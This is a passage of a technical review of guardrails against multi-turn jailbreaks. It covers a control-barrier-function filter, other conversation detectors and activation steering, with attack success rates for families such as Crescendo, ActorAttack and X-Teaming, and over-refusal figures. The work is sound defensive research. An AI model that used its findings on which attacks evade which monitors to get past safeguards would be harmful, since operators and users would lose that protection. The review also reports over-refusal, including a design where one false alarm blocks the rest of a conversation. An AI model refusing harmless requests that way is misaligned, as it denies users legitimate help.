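*L*(SS) = *s*ₖ max{0, *h*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ) + *η*}

Here *s*ₖ is +1 for a safe turn and −1 for an unsafe one, so a positive score raises the loss on a safe turn and lowers it on an unsafe turn. The published formula takes *s*ₖ from the network's predicted label, which is probably a mistake. With *η* = 0, as in training, the loss would then never be positive, but the paper's training curves show positive values for it. Using the judge's label instead would explain the curves and fit the stated purpose.

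The invariance loss looks one turn ahead:

*L*(SI) = max{0, *h*(*f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ), *u*ₖ₊₁) + *η*}

Since *f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ) is the new state *x*ₖ, this penalizes a positive score for the next query. The penalty applies to all but the last *κ* turns, with *κ* = 3 by default, on the assumption that an attack conversation stays well inside the safe set until shortly before the end. In a six-turn conversation, it covers the scores at turns 2, 3 and 4, whatever their labels.

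Hu and colleagues give the first two losses a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 100. They formulate the training as a single joint problem, but they fitted *f* and *g* first and then trained *h* using them.

### Training data and test design

The training conversations came from running four published attack programs, Crescendo, ActorAttack, Opposite-day and Acronym, against GPT-3.5. Crescendo escalates gradually from innocuous questions, ActorAttack approaches its goal through related people or things, and Opposite-day starts from the reverse of the harmful goal. The programs produced 5,327 conversations, of which 2,254 (42%) ended in a successful jailbreak. GPT-4o rated every turn from 1 to 5.

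All of these conversations were attacks, so the network's examples of safe turns were opening moves and failed attempts rather than turns from ordinary conversations.

The test used 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and three of the attack programs. Hu and colleagues left out Acronym because it often succeeded in a single turn. An attack could send up to eight queries, and GPT-4o judged whether it had succeeded. GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, so any systematic errors in its judgment would tend to make the filter look more effective than it was. These attacks are static because the programs react to the language model's replies but don't use the predictor's scores.

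The table gives attack success rates without and with the filter. The over-refusal rate comes from XSTest.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.5% → 4.0% | 56.0% → 23.5% | 78.5% → 37.5% | 7.8% → 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
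| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o results use a margin of *η* = 0.001. The paper does not state the margin for the two newer models, but it is probably the same.

A filter trained only on conversations with GPT-3.5 also protects models from other developers, but the protection is very uneven. ActorAttack's success rate falls by at least 80% on every model in the table, while about a quarter of Crescendo attacks on GPT-4o still succeed. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded for 60 of the 200 goals with the filter and 74 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

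The filter seems to interfere with harmless questions more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, than on XSTest. Hu and colleagues counted an MMLU answer as wrong whenever the filter blocked the question. At *η* = 0.001, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0 to 62.7, which means the filter blocked about 28% of the questions GPT-4o would otherwise have answered correctly. They attribute the drop to general-knowledge questions that lack context and that the filter had not seen in training. On MTBench, which consists of short conversations scored out of 10, GPT-4o's score fell less, from 9.35 to 8.77.

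For comparison, two open models were fine-tuned to refuse, using the same attack queries with refusals in place of the harmful responses. On Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning lowered the success rate of ActorAttack from 42.5% to 7.0% and of Crescendo from 45.0% to 26.5%, but Opposite-day rose from 40.5% to 44.0%. With the filter at *η* = 0.001 instead, the three rates were 4.0%, 18.0% and 15.0%. Phi-4 showed the same pattern. But the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 63.3 on MMLU, compared with 46.7 with the filter.

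### Which parts of the training matter

Hu and colleagues retrained the predictor, leaving out one of the two control-theoretic losses at a time. These tests use *η* = 0, so the attack success rates are higher than in the main results. The figures are for GPT-3.5.

| Training | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58.5% | 56.0% | 78.5% | 7.8% |
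| Without the invariance loss | 38.5% | 55.5% | 70.5% | 13.0% |
| Without the safe-set loss | 20.5% | 55.5% | 74.0% | 12.6% |
| All four losses | 13.5% | 43.0% | 65.5% | 7.8% |

Both losses help on GPT-3.5, and without either of them the filter has almost no effect against Crescendo. The results are less consistent on Llama-3-8B, where removing the safe-set loss left Opposite-day's success rate unchanged at 31.0% and removing the invariance loss raised Crescendo's only from 36.0% to 38.5%.

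The number of exempt turns, *κ*, also affects how often attacks succeed, but the pattern is hard to explain. On GPT-3.5, ActorAttack succeeded in 44.5% of cases with *κ* = 2, 13.5% with *κ* = 3 and 19.5% with *κ* = 4. The right value depends on how many turns before the end a typical attack becomes dangerous, and the developers can only guess that number.

The choice of embedding model had an effect of similar size. With the smaller DistilRoBERTa, Opposite-day's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 31.0% to 11.5%, but over-refusal rose from 10.4% to 14.3%. The published comparisons do not include a predictor with the same embeddings and labels but no learned dynamics, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from modelling the conversation as a system and how much from training on attack queries.

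### Attack families left out of training

To estimate how well the filter would stop new kinds of attack, Hu and colleagues left whole attack families out of its training. When only ActorAttack was left out, it succeeded 6.5% of the time on both Llama-3-8B and Phi-4, compared with 4.0% and 1.5% against the fully trained filter at *η* = 0.001. When Opposite-day was also left out, ActorAttack's success rate rose to 17.5% on Llama-3-8B and 15.5% on Phi-4. Opposite-day succeeded 15.0% of the time on both models, close to its rate with full training.

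The predictor clearly learned something that carries over from one family to another. But on ActorAttack it was only one goal in 200 better than fine-tuning on the same reduced data, which left the attack at 18.0% and 16.0%. Fine-tuning did worse on Opposite-day, at 21.0%.

They also tested the filter on attacks from outside their four families. It reduced the success of RedQueen, another multi-turn attack, though it worked less well in longer conversations. It also cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 76.7% to 20.1% for MHJ conversations that other researchers had condensed into single prompts.

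Results were less favourable in a test by other researchers. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) placed the released version of the filter, with a threshold of 0, in front of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it against seven attack families with 120 goals each. Their own defence, also called TRACE, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to write out a benign and a hostile reading of the conversation before it answers.

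| Attack family | No defence | Barrier function | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

At the same threshold, Hu and colleagues found that the filter cut Crescendo's success rate by a fifth (on Llama-3-8B) and ActorAttack's by far more, and Miah and colleagues found the same. The filter also stops nearly all ICON attacks, which were not in its training data, but hardly any from X-Teaming. Exposure during training alone does not explain these differences, since Crescendo was in the training data and still succeeded 60% of the time.

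The comparison with TRACE is somewhat unfair because its developers trained it on five of the seven attack families, though it also did well on the other two, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA. The barrier function's higher margin of 0.001 would probably have stopped more attacks but also caused more false alarms. Even with a margin of 0, the share of harmless but sensitive PHTest questions that got a full answer fell from 93.2% to 82.5%. On XSTest, the share fell only from 92.8% to 92.4%.

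### The comparison with guard models

Hu and colleagues also compared their predictor with guard models on single prompts with no prior conversation. The table gives F1 scores.

| Predictor | HarmBench | Aegis | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 9.6 | 31.9 | 12.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 11.8 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama Guard, 7 billion | 67.2 | 74.1 | 56.0 |
| Barrier function, default embedding | 81.1 | 74.8 | 57.2 |
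| Barrier function, DistilRoBERTa | 84.8 | 74.0 | 61.7 |

The barrier function performs best on all three sets with about 0.1 billion parameters, nearly all in the embedding model. However, the baselines are old, and the table omits WildGuard and all later guards, such as Qwen3Guard.

The F1 scores also come from a much stricter decision rule than the one the filter used in the attack tests. A prompt counted as harmless only if its most likely label was 1, so labels 2, 3 and 4 counted as harmful. Suppose label 2 gets a probability of 0.60 and the unsafe label gets 0.10. The filter would let this prompt through by a wide margin (*h* = −0.50), but the F1 test would count it as harmful.

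Even the stricter classifier misses about 32% of the plainly worded harmful requests in HarmBench, and Llama Guard misses about 49%. These rates follow from their F1 scores of 81.1 and 67.2. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so false alarms are impossible and F1 depends only on the miss rate.

### Detectors that read the whole conversation

Other detectors published in 2026 use the text of the conversation directly instead of a learned state. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the security company Zscaler that takes both the user's messages and the model's answers as input. Long conversations require a lot of computation because a transformer compares every token with every other. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each needs about 38 million comparisons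 per layer, so the detector encodes each turn separately, which needs only 1.6 million. A second, smaller network then compares the summaries of the turns with one another and combines them with individual tokens from any turn.

The detector's training set contained 98,626 conversations, about half of them safe, including benign ones built to resemble attacks. On 14,038 test conversations, the detector missed 7.9% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model tested as a judge, missed 21.7% and flagged 5.8%. Replacing the detector's second network with a simple average of the turn summaries raised the miss rate to 24.4% and the false-positive rate to 4.6%. An average dilutes one revealing turn among many harmless ones and discards the order of the turns. Modelling the relation between turns clearly improves this detector, but the barrier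 function's ablations don't include the same comparison.

The 7.9% doesn't measure how often the detector would prevent harm. Hu, Salih and colleagues define a jailbreak as a conversation in which any answer contains harmful content, and they remove only the final answer before classifying the conversation. In some conversations, the detector's input may therefore have included a harmful answer that the user had already received. Jailbreaks also make up 42% of the test set. If one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak, only about 3% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

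*THRD*, which needs no training, adds up risk with a formula. At each turn, language-model judges rate the current query from 1 to 5 (*R*), check the history for signs of escalation, and sometimes check whether an earlier answer could have helped an attacker. The score is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *Ω*,

where *Ω* combines the warnings from the history and the answer. A query that looks harmless (*R* = 1) gets the full addition from earlier turns, and one that is openly dangerous (*R* = 5) gets none, because it needs none. The score also gets a fixed increase when risk has risen steadily over three turns. Ma and colleagues report attack success rates between 0.2% and 4.0% on two small models, including against X-Teaming, which the barrier function barely affected in the test by Miah and colleagues. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models. That test has only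 single questions, so it misses the design's main cost to users. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation, so a single false alarm ends it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, object that most such detectors have no stated criterion for a violation, only trained weights, prompts or scoring rules. This applies to the barrier function too, since nobody can read its safe set. SpecGuard uses ten written rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. A rule might be triggered when a user pursues a harmful goal at one turn and the assistant gives substantive help at the next. Each alarm identifies the rule and the turns that triggered it. Every rule requires evidence that the assistant helped, so the system has to generate each answer and hold it back during the check, and cannot screen a query before generating an answer.

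Mishra and colleagues track accumulated risk with three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its starting topic, how much sensitive information the answers have disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. A fixed weighted sum of these signals was barely better than chance, so they trained a small recurrent network on the signals and other features of each turn. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is chance. After training only on synthetic conversations, the network reached 0.919 on a set with 750 human-written attacks and 222 benign conversations. When they tested on an attack family left out of training, the average AUROC was only 0.647 after training on four families and 0.259, worse than guessing, after training on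 two. They therefore limit their claims to attacks like those in the training data.

Mishra and colleagues also found a flaw in CoSafe, an existing collection of multi-turn attacks. Every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison case has one, so a detector that only counted turns would score perfectly. They therefore gave all conversations in their human-written test three user turns. On that test, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 when given the full transcript, without training on accumulated risk. Part of both scores may reflect style, because the attacks came from CoSafe and the benign conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats.

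## What does a barrier function guarantee, and does the guarantee hold for a language model?

A barrier function can guarantee that a system which starts in a chosen set of states never leaves it. The proof holds only if the function correctly marks the safe states and the equations for how the system moves are right. Engineers can check both conditions for some robots. Hu and colleagues check neither for conversations, so their safety certificate covers their own networks' predictions but not the answers users receive.

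### The barrier condition

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write a system's dynamics as an equation for how fast its state *x* changes:

*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *u* is the input, such as braking, *f* gives the motion without any input, and *g* determines how strongly the input acts. Both *f* and *g* are known equations, unlike the networks *f* and *g* in the dialogue model. The safe set contains every state at which a function *b*(*x*) is zero or more, and the aim is to make this set forward invariant.

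In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo worked out that a set is invariant exactly when *b* never decreases at the edge, where *b* = 0. His condition gives a controller no guidance inside the set. Some later methods required that *b* never decrease anywhere, which is stricter than necessary, because a car could then never get closer to an obstacle, even from far away. The modern condition lets *b* fall, but ever more slowly near the edge:

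rate of change of *b* ≥ −*α*(*b*(*x*))

The function *α* increases with *b* and is zero when *b* is zero, so the permitted rate of decrease falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. If every state has an allowed input that satisfies the inequality, *b* is a control barrier function. Ames and colleagues' main theorem is that any sufficiently smooth controller that always uses such an input keeps the system in the safe set, provided the slope of *b* is not zero at the edge.

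Engineers often use the condition as a filter on an existing controller. The filter leaves a control input unchanged if it satisfies the condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest one that does.

Papers differ on which sign means safe. Ames and colleagues treat *b* ≥ 0 as safe, while *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) treats positive values as unsafe. Hu and colleagues' barrier *φ* must also be negative in the safe set. Negating the function converts one convention into the other.

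### A worked case

Suppose a vehicle moves along a line and must not go below position 0. The state *x* is its position and the input *u* is its velocity, so *ẋ* = *u*. The safe set is *x* ≥ 0, the barrier is *b*(*x*) = *x*, and *α*(*b*) = *b*. The condition becomes

*u* ≥ −*x*.

At *x* = 2, a driver requests *u* = −3, and the filter changes this to −2. The lowest value it allows is −1 at *x* = 1 and −0.1 at *x* = 0.1. If the driver keeps requesting −3, the position follows *x*(*t*) = 2e^(−*t*), which approaches 0 but never reaches it.

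Now suppose a network has learned the barrier slightly wrong, as *x* + 0.3. The same rule gives *u* ≥ −(*x* + 0.3). At position 0, where the vehicle should stop, the filter still allows a velocity of −0.3. The vehicle crosses 0 after about two seconds and keeps moving towards −0.3. The theorem still holds, but for the set *x* ≥ −0.3 instead of *x* ≥ 0. The filter's own calculations would not reveal the mistake, because the learned barrier satisfies the inequality at every moment.

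The rule also assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it chose a velocity of −2 at *x* = 2 and held it for 1.5 seconds, the vehicle would end at −1. Systems that move in steps, as conversations do, need a condition on the next state itself. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, use

*b*(next state) ≥ (1 − *α*Δ*t*) *b*(current state),

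where *α* is now a constant and Δ*t* is the length of a step. If *αΔt* is at most 1, a nonnegative *b* stays nonnegative. To enforce this, the filter has to know what the next state will be.

A robot can recover from small errors in the dynamics. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the same rule drives it back. In the worked case, the filter would require a velocity of at least +0.5 at *x* = −0.5. This recovery is less useful for a language model, because returning to safe outputs doesn't take back a harmful answer the user has already received.

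### What verification takes for a robot

It is easy to write a function that marks the unsafe states correctly, which So and colleagues call a candidate barrier. It becomes a valid barrier only if an allowed input can satisfy the barrier condition at every state marked safe, and limits on the input often prevent this. For example, suppose a vehicle's acceleration must lie between −1 and 1, and a rule says its speed towards the boundary may not exceed its distance from it. A vehicle at distance 4 with speed 4 satisfies the rule but needs a distance of 8 to stop. Every rule that limits speed to a multiple of the distance fails in the same way, unless the multiple is zero, which forbids any movement towards the boundary.

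Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, showed how to learn a barrier and prove that it is valid. (Robey is also an author of the dialogue paper.) They assume that the equations of motion are known and that an expert, such as a human driver, has recorded safe behaviour. The learned function has to meet three requirements, each with a margin:

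- *b* is clearly positive at states the expert visited, except those close to the edge of the visited region.
- *b* is clearly negative at points sampled from a layer around that region.
- The expert's recorded input satisfies the barrier condition, with room to spare, at each recorded state.

For a neural network, training turns each requirement into a hinge loss, such as max{0, *γ* − *b*(*x*)} for a required margin *γ*. This loss is zero when the requirement holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

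A function that meets the requirements at the sampled states may still violate them between samples. Robey and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz constant *L*, an upper limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If every state in the region lies within a distance *ε* of a sample, the function's value at that state differs from its value at the sample by at most *Lε*. The requirement therefore holds everywhere in the region if every sample meets it by a margin greater than *Lε*.

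Their two-dimensional example shows how demanding this is. With a margin of 0.01 for the barrier condition and a sample spacing of about 0.0167, the quantity in that condition had to change by no more than 0.6 per unit of distance. They computed the slopes at the samples and confirmed that all the requirements held.

Verification of this kind therefore needs the equations of motion, samples dense enough to cover the region, and reliable bounds on how steep the learned function and its gradient can be. The number of samples grows as (*r*/*ε*)^*d*, where *r* is the width of the region, *ε* is the spacing between samples, and *d* is the number of dimensions. A region ten times as wide as the spacing needs about 100 samples in two dimensions and a million in six. The state in Hu and colleagues' dialogue model has 768 dimensions, so it would need about 10^768 samples. Expert data can reduce the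 number by confining the problem to the states that matter, but nobody has shown that conversations occupy a small enough region.

The bounds are also hard to get for deep networks. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and a simple upper bound is usually far too loose. Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for estimating the Lipschitz constant of a network's gradient except taking samples after training.

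In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) dropped the requirement that the equations be exact. Their method still needs models of the dynamics and the measurements, and someone has to supply a bound on the error of each model. They tested it on camera images in a driving simulator.

The labels can also cause problems. Many methods for training neural barriers need a set of states labelled safe. So and colleagues show that if this set is too large, no valid barrier fits the labels, and the trained network violates the condition somewhere. If it is too small, the barrier is valid but too cautious. Without these labels, training can reach zero loss with a barrier that counts every state as unsafe.

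Hu and colleagues' training data probably has the first of these problems. GPT-4o rated each answer separately, so a turn just before a successful jailbreak is labeled safe. Their invariance loss exempts the last few turns of each conversation for this reason, but the ordinary classification loss still uses their labels.

To avoid labelling a safe set, So and colleagues start from a controller. For each state, they compute the greatest danger the system would meet if that controller kept running. This number can't increase as the system moves along its path, because the danger still ahead was already counted when the number was first computed. It is therefore a valid barrier whichever controller they choose, although a poor controller gives a small safe set. They trained networks to estimate it for systems including a simulated F-16 jet with 16 state variables. The proof applies to the exact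 number, which a network only approximates, so an engineer still has to verify the trained network.

### The certificate for conversations

Hu and colleagues call a language model invariantly safe if there is a set of safe answers such that, whenever all the answers so far lie in the set, the next one does too, whichever plausible query the user sends. Control theory requires only one safe input, but here every plausible input has to be safe because the user chooses it.

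Their theorem gives two inequalities that must hold at each turn *k*:

*φ*ₖ(*x*ₖ₋₁) < 0

max *φ*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *û*)) < 0

Here *φ* is the highest score *h* of any plausible query, plus a margin *η*, and the network *f* predicts the next state. The first inequality means that the predictor would pass every query the user might send now. The second means that, whatever the user sends now, the predictor would also pass every query that might follow.

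The proof uses the first inequality to show that if the highest score plus the margin is negative, then *h* is negative for every plausible query. By the definition of *h*, the network then gives some safe label a higher probability than the unsafe label. The proof concludes that the answer has a safe label and is therefore safe. But a network can predict a safe label for a query that gets a harmful answer. The conclusion follows only if the predictor never does this, and the theorem does not state that condition.

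In the published tests, every query that reached the language model with the filter on had a score below −*η*, yet more than a third of the Opposite-day attacks on GPT-3.5 still succeeded. Unless GPT-4o misjudged all of those answers, predictions of "safe" are often wrong, which is the same kind of error as learning *x* + 0.3 instead of *x*.

The proof then uses the second inequality to cover the next turn. It takes the worst state that *f* predicts after the current query and applies the same argument to every query that might follow. This part concerns the learned dynamics, and a real conversation may develop differently. Hu and colleagues assume that the embeddings and states stay the same when the language model answers the same queries again with a different random seed. But they ran their tests at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random, so two runs can give different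 answers. They also applied dynamics learned from GPT-3.5 to models from other developers. The theorem does not allow for errors in *f*, unlike the method of Lindemann and colleagues.

The result also covers less time than a guarantee in control theory. Ames and colleagues' condition must hold for all states in a region, and once an engineer has verified it, the system stays safe for as long as it runs under a suitable controller. Hu and colleagues' inequalities must hold at the conversation's current state and again at every later turn. Meeting them at turn 3 covers the answers at turns 3 and 4, but the answer at turn 5 needs a new check.

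### The worst possible query

Hu and colleagues assume that the attack queries in their data are the worst ones available, an assumption that comes from a corollary to the theorem. Each observed query must have the highest score *h* of all plausible queries at its turn, and it must lead to the state in which the next query scores highest. If both conditions hold, checking the observed queries is as good as checking all plausible queries.

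The assumption fits these attacks poorly. An attacker who escalates gradually starts with innocuous queries because they don't look dangerous, so the opening query is unlikely to have the highest score available. If the user sends a query that scores −0.40 when another available query scores +0.02, −0.40 would still count as the maximum under the corollary, and the conversation would count as safe.

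"Worst" here also means the highest score from the predictor, and high-scoring queries are the easiest for the filter to block. The most dangerous query for an operator is one that gets a harmful answer despite a low score, and taking a maximum over scores does not help find it.

The running filter scores only the query that the user sent, without computing a maximum. Hu and colleagues defend this by saying that they follow the Q-filter from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory used to determine the states from which a system can still avoid failure. They say they introduced the worst-case query to connect the barrier function with the Q-filter in theory.

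A Q-filter does check only the proposed action, and it can do so legitimately because its score already accounts for the future. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the formula for AI agents. Let *ℓ* be the distance from failure, negative once failure has occurred. The value *V* of a state is the smallest distance that will occur from then on if the agent acts as safely as possible. Leaving out the averaging over uncertain outcomes, the score of an action is

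*Q* = min{*ℓ*(next state), *V*(next state)}.

For example, a shopping agent has $500 and must keep at least $400 in the account. It proposes an $80 purchase, which would leave a margin of $20. If a $30 payment is due next and the agent can't cancel it, the margin would then fall to −$10. *Q* is therefore −10 and the filter blocks the purchase, even though the purchase alone would leave more than $400 in the account. If the agent can cancel the payment, *Q* is 20 and the filter allows the purchase.

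Hu and colleagues' score *h* rates the current turn, not the danger of later ones, because its labels are GPT-4o's ratings of the current answer. The invariance loss involves the next query, but it only pushes that query's score down and doesn't raise the current score when later turns are dangerous. The filter therefore resembles a Q-filter in that it checks one proposed input, but it lacks the guarantee that a true *Q* would give. The case for using it rests on its measured attack success rates.

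### Barriers inside the language model

Other methods apply barrier functions while the language model is generating text. Miyaoka and Inoue proposed one of the first, CBF-LLM, in 2024. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) describes it as constraining the probabilities of the next token. Its barrier comes from a classifier that scores text for safety. Because the method acts on the text itself, it does not need to predict how a conversation will develop. However, the guarantee covers only the classifier's score, so harmful text can still get through if the classifier scores it as safe.

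*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey of control theory for neural networks, reports a more general proof that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier defines a control barrier function for almost every choice of a language model's weights. The control input is one extra token placed before the text. The result supports using control theory here because it means the prefix can generally keep the classifier's score in the safe range. It has the same limit, however, since it does not show that text with a safe score is harmless.

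*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* raises a different objection, that CBF-LLM and similar methods react to danger instead of detecting early that a text is heading towards it, and do not model the worst way the text could continue. It proposes BRT-Align, which applies reachability analysis to the language model's internal states.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, also work with internal states, in a method called BarrierSteer. At each token, the language model computes a vector of activations, which is the state *s*ₜ. A small network *b* learns to separate the states that occur in harmful answers from those in safe ones, using the hinge losses

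*L*(safe) = Σ max{0, −*b*(*s*)}

*L*(unsafe) = Σ max{0, *b*(*s*) + *ε*}.

The first sum penalises negative values on safe states, and the second penalises values above −*ε* on unsafe states. The labels are crude because every token of a harmful answer counts as unsafe, including harmless opening words.

When *b*(*s*ₜ) is negative, BarrierSteer changes the state. The model's own step from the previous state is *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁. The method looks for the step *u* that is closest to this one and satisfies

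∇*b*(*s*ₜ) · *u* + *α* *b*(*s*ₜ) ≥ 0,

where ∇*b* is the gradient of the barrier. It then replaces *s*ₜ with *s*ₜ₋₁ + *u*. Suppose the state is a single number, *b*(*s*) = *s* and *α* = 0.01. If the state moves from 0.2 to −0.4, the model's own step is −0.6. The condition requires *u* to be at least 0.004, so the new state is 0.204.

Tran and colleagues prove that such a step satisfies the barrier condition, assuming that *b* is smooth and that a simple one-step approximation describes how the state moves near the current token. They do not claim that the approximation holds for a whole answer, so they repeat the check at every token. The guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing what people mean by harmful. It applies to internal states and does not give a worst-case guarantee for the text.

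The guarantee is also weak for a state that is already outside the safe region. With *α* = 0.01, the condition requires *b*'s remaining shortfall to shrink by only 1% at each token, so 37% of the original shortfall could remain after 100 tokens.

The table shows the attack success rate without and with BarrierSteer at *α* = 0.01. The barriers were trained on the same nine static attacks used in the test, but with different harmful requests, and the training data did not include the adaptive attack. The GSM8K score is the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly.

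| Model | Nine static attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal on XSTest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

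The static results are excellent on all four models, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.6% on Llama 2 7B. The Gemma rate had a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs. The same theorem applies to all four models, so it can't explain the difference. The loss of general ability also varies between models. Tran and colleagues describe it as small, but Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score fell by almost half.

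A stronger correction helps against the adaptive attack but makes the model much less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising *α* to 1 lowered the attack's success rate to 2.7%. It also raised over-refusal to 76.9% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8%.

One advantage of the mathematics is that it makes barriers easy to combine. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm and merged them with

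*B* = −(1/*κ*) ln Σₖ e^(−*κb*ₖ),

where *κ* is a positive constant. *B* is always slightly lower than the lowest of the 14 values, so if *B* is nonnegative, all of them are. On requests from the 14 categories, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with the merged one. When simple linear classifiers replaced the neural barriers, the last figure rose to 2.9%.

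### Guarantees about outcomes

Pandya and colleagues define failure as an outcome in the world, such as a car crash or an empty bank account, so no classifier has to decide whether a text is harmful. They also object that refusing is not always safe, because an agent that declines to steer a car heading for an obstacle causes the accident. Their guardrail therefore combines a monitor that estimates *Q* for each proposed action with a fallback policy that supplies a safer action when the estimate is not positive.

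With the exact *Q*, such a filter would prevent every avoidable failure and otherwise not interfere with the agent. The exact *Q* cannot be computed for an agent that reads text, so Pandya and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error in a simulator. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the resulting filter was more accurate than guardrails trained on text labels and did not make the agents worse at their tasks. The proof does not cover the approximation, so the evidence that it works comes only from these tests.

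The approach suits agents better than chat. A simulator can show whether a car crashed, but not whether someone used a chat answer to hurt people months later. To measure a chat answer's distance from failure, a developer would again need a judge to rate the text.

Gadginmath and colleagues prove a full guarantee for models that generate images or robot movements by removing noise step by step. They correct each step so that the final result satisfies a given constraint. The proof holds at every step because the computer runs the whole process and knows the random noise before it chooses the correction. In their experiments, every result met its constraint. For a language model, the main obstacle is the lack of a formula for harmful text that could serve as the constraint. The motion of the model's internal states is less of a problem, because a computer runs that process too.

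Baheri and Wei's *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (October 2026) presents a certificate for agents that use tools, for example to edit or delete files. It gets close to the practical problem by avoiding text almost entirely. An engineer describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory. A filter lists the tool calls permitted in each situation, and logs of earlier runs show what usually follows each call. From these, Baheri and Wei compute an upper limit on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm during a task of limited length.

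The limit holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, for any agent that obeys the filter, including one that is trying to cause harm. An operator can therefore replace the language model without computing a new certificate. The proof depends on five stated conditions:

- The recorded facts and the chosen tool call determine the probabilities of what happens next, so the rest of the history makes no difference.
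- Harm is permanent once it has occurred.
- The agent can always stop safely and hand over to a person.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call.
- The engineer knows every outcome that a tool call could have, though not how likely each one is.

The calculation allows for harm that has not appeared in the logs. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 uses of a tool call with three possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the harmful outcome never occurred. With 50 combinations of situation and call to cover at 95% confidence, the formula still allows for a 6.6% chance of harm from one use. With 100,000 records, the figure falls to 0.66%. The guarantee fails if the engineer leaves the harmful outcome off the list of possible outcomes.

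Baheri and Wei also bound how much the guarantee weakens when the first condition is violated. If the history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of *τ*, the limit rises by at most *Tτ*/2 over a task of *T* steps. With *τ* = 0.01 and 20 steps, that is an extra 10 percentage points. In tests with seven agents, six of them built on language models, the filter prevented every unsafe outcome in 1,050 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of unsafe outcomes could still be as high as about 0.3%.

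In principle, the same mathematics could describe a chat, with the user as the agent and the language model as the environment. The guarantee would then cover every possible user, including attackers. But the engineer would have to sort all queries into a finite number of types, so that any two queries of the same type are equally likely to get a harmful answer in the same recorded situation. Jailbreaks violate this condition because attackers reword a request until the model answers it.

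## How is a score turned into a decision, and does calibration survive adversarial inputs?

Turning a score into a decision involves calibrating the scores, so that they match the observed frequency of harm, and choosing a threshold. An operator can choose a threshold without calibration by trying several on labelled prompts, but calibrated scores show the risk of letting a particular prompt through.

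### Measuring calibration

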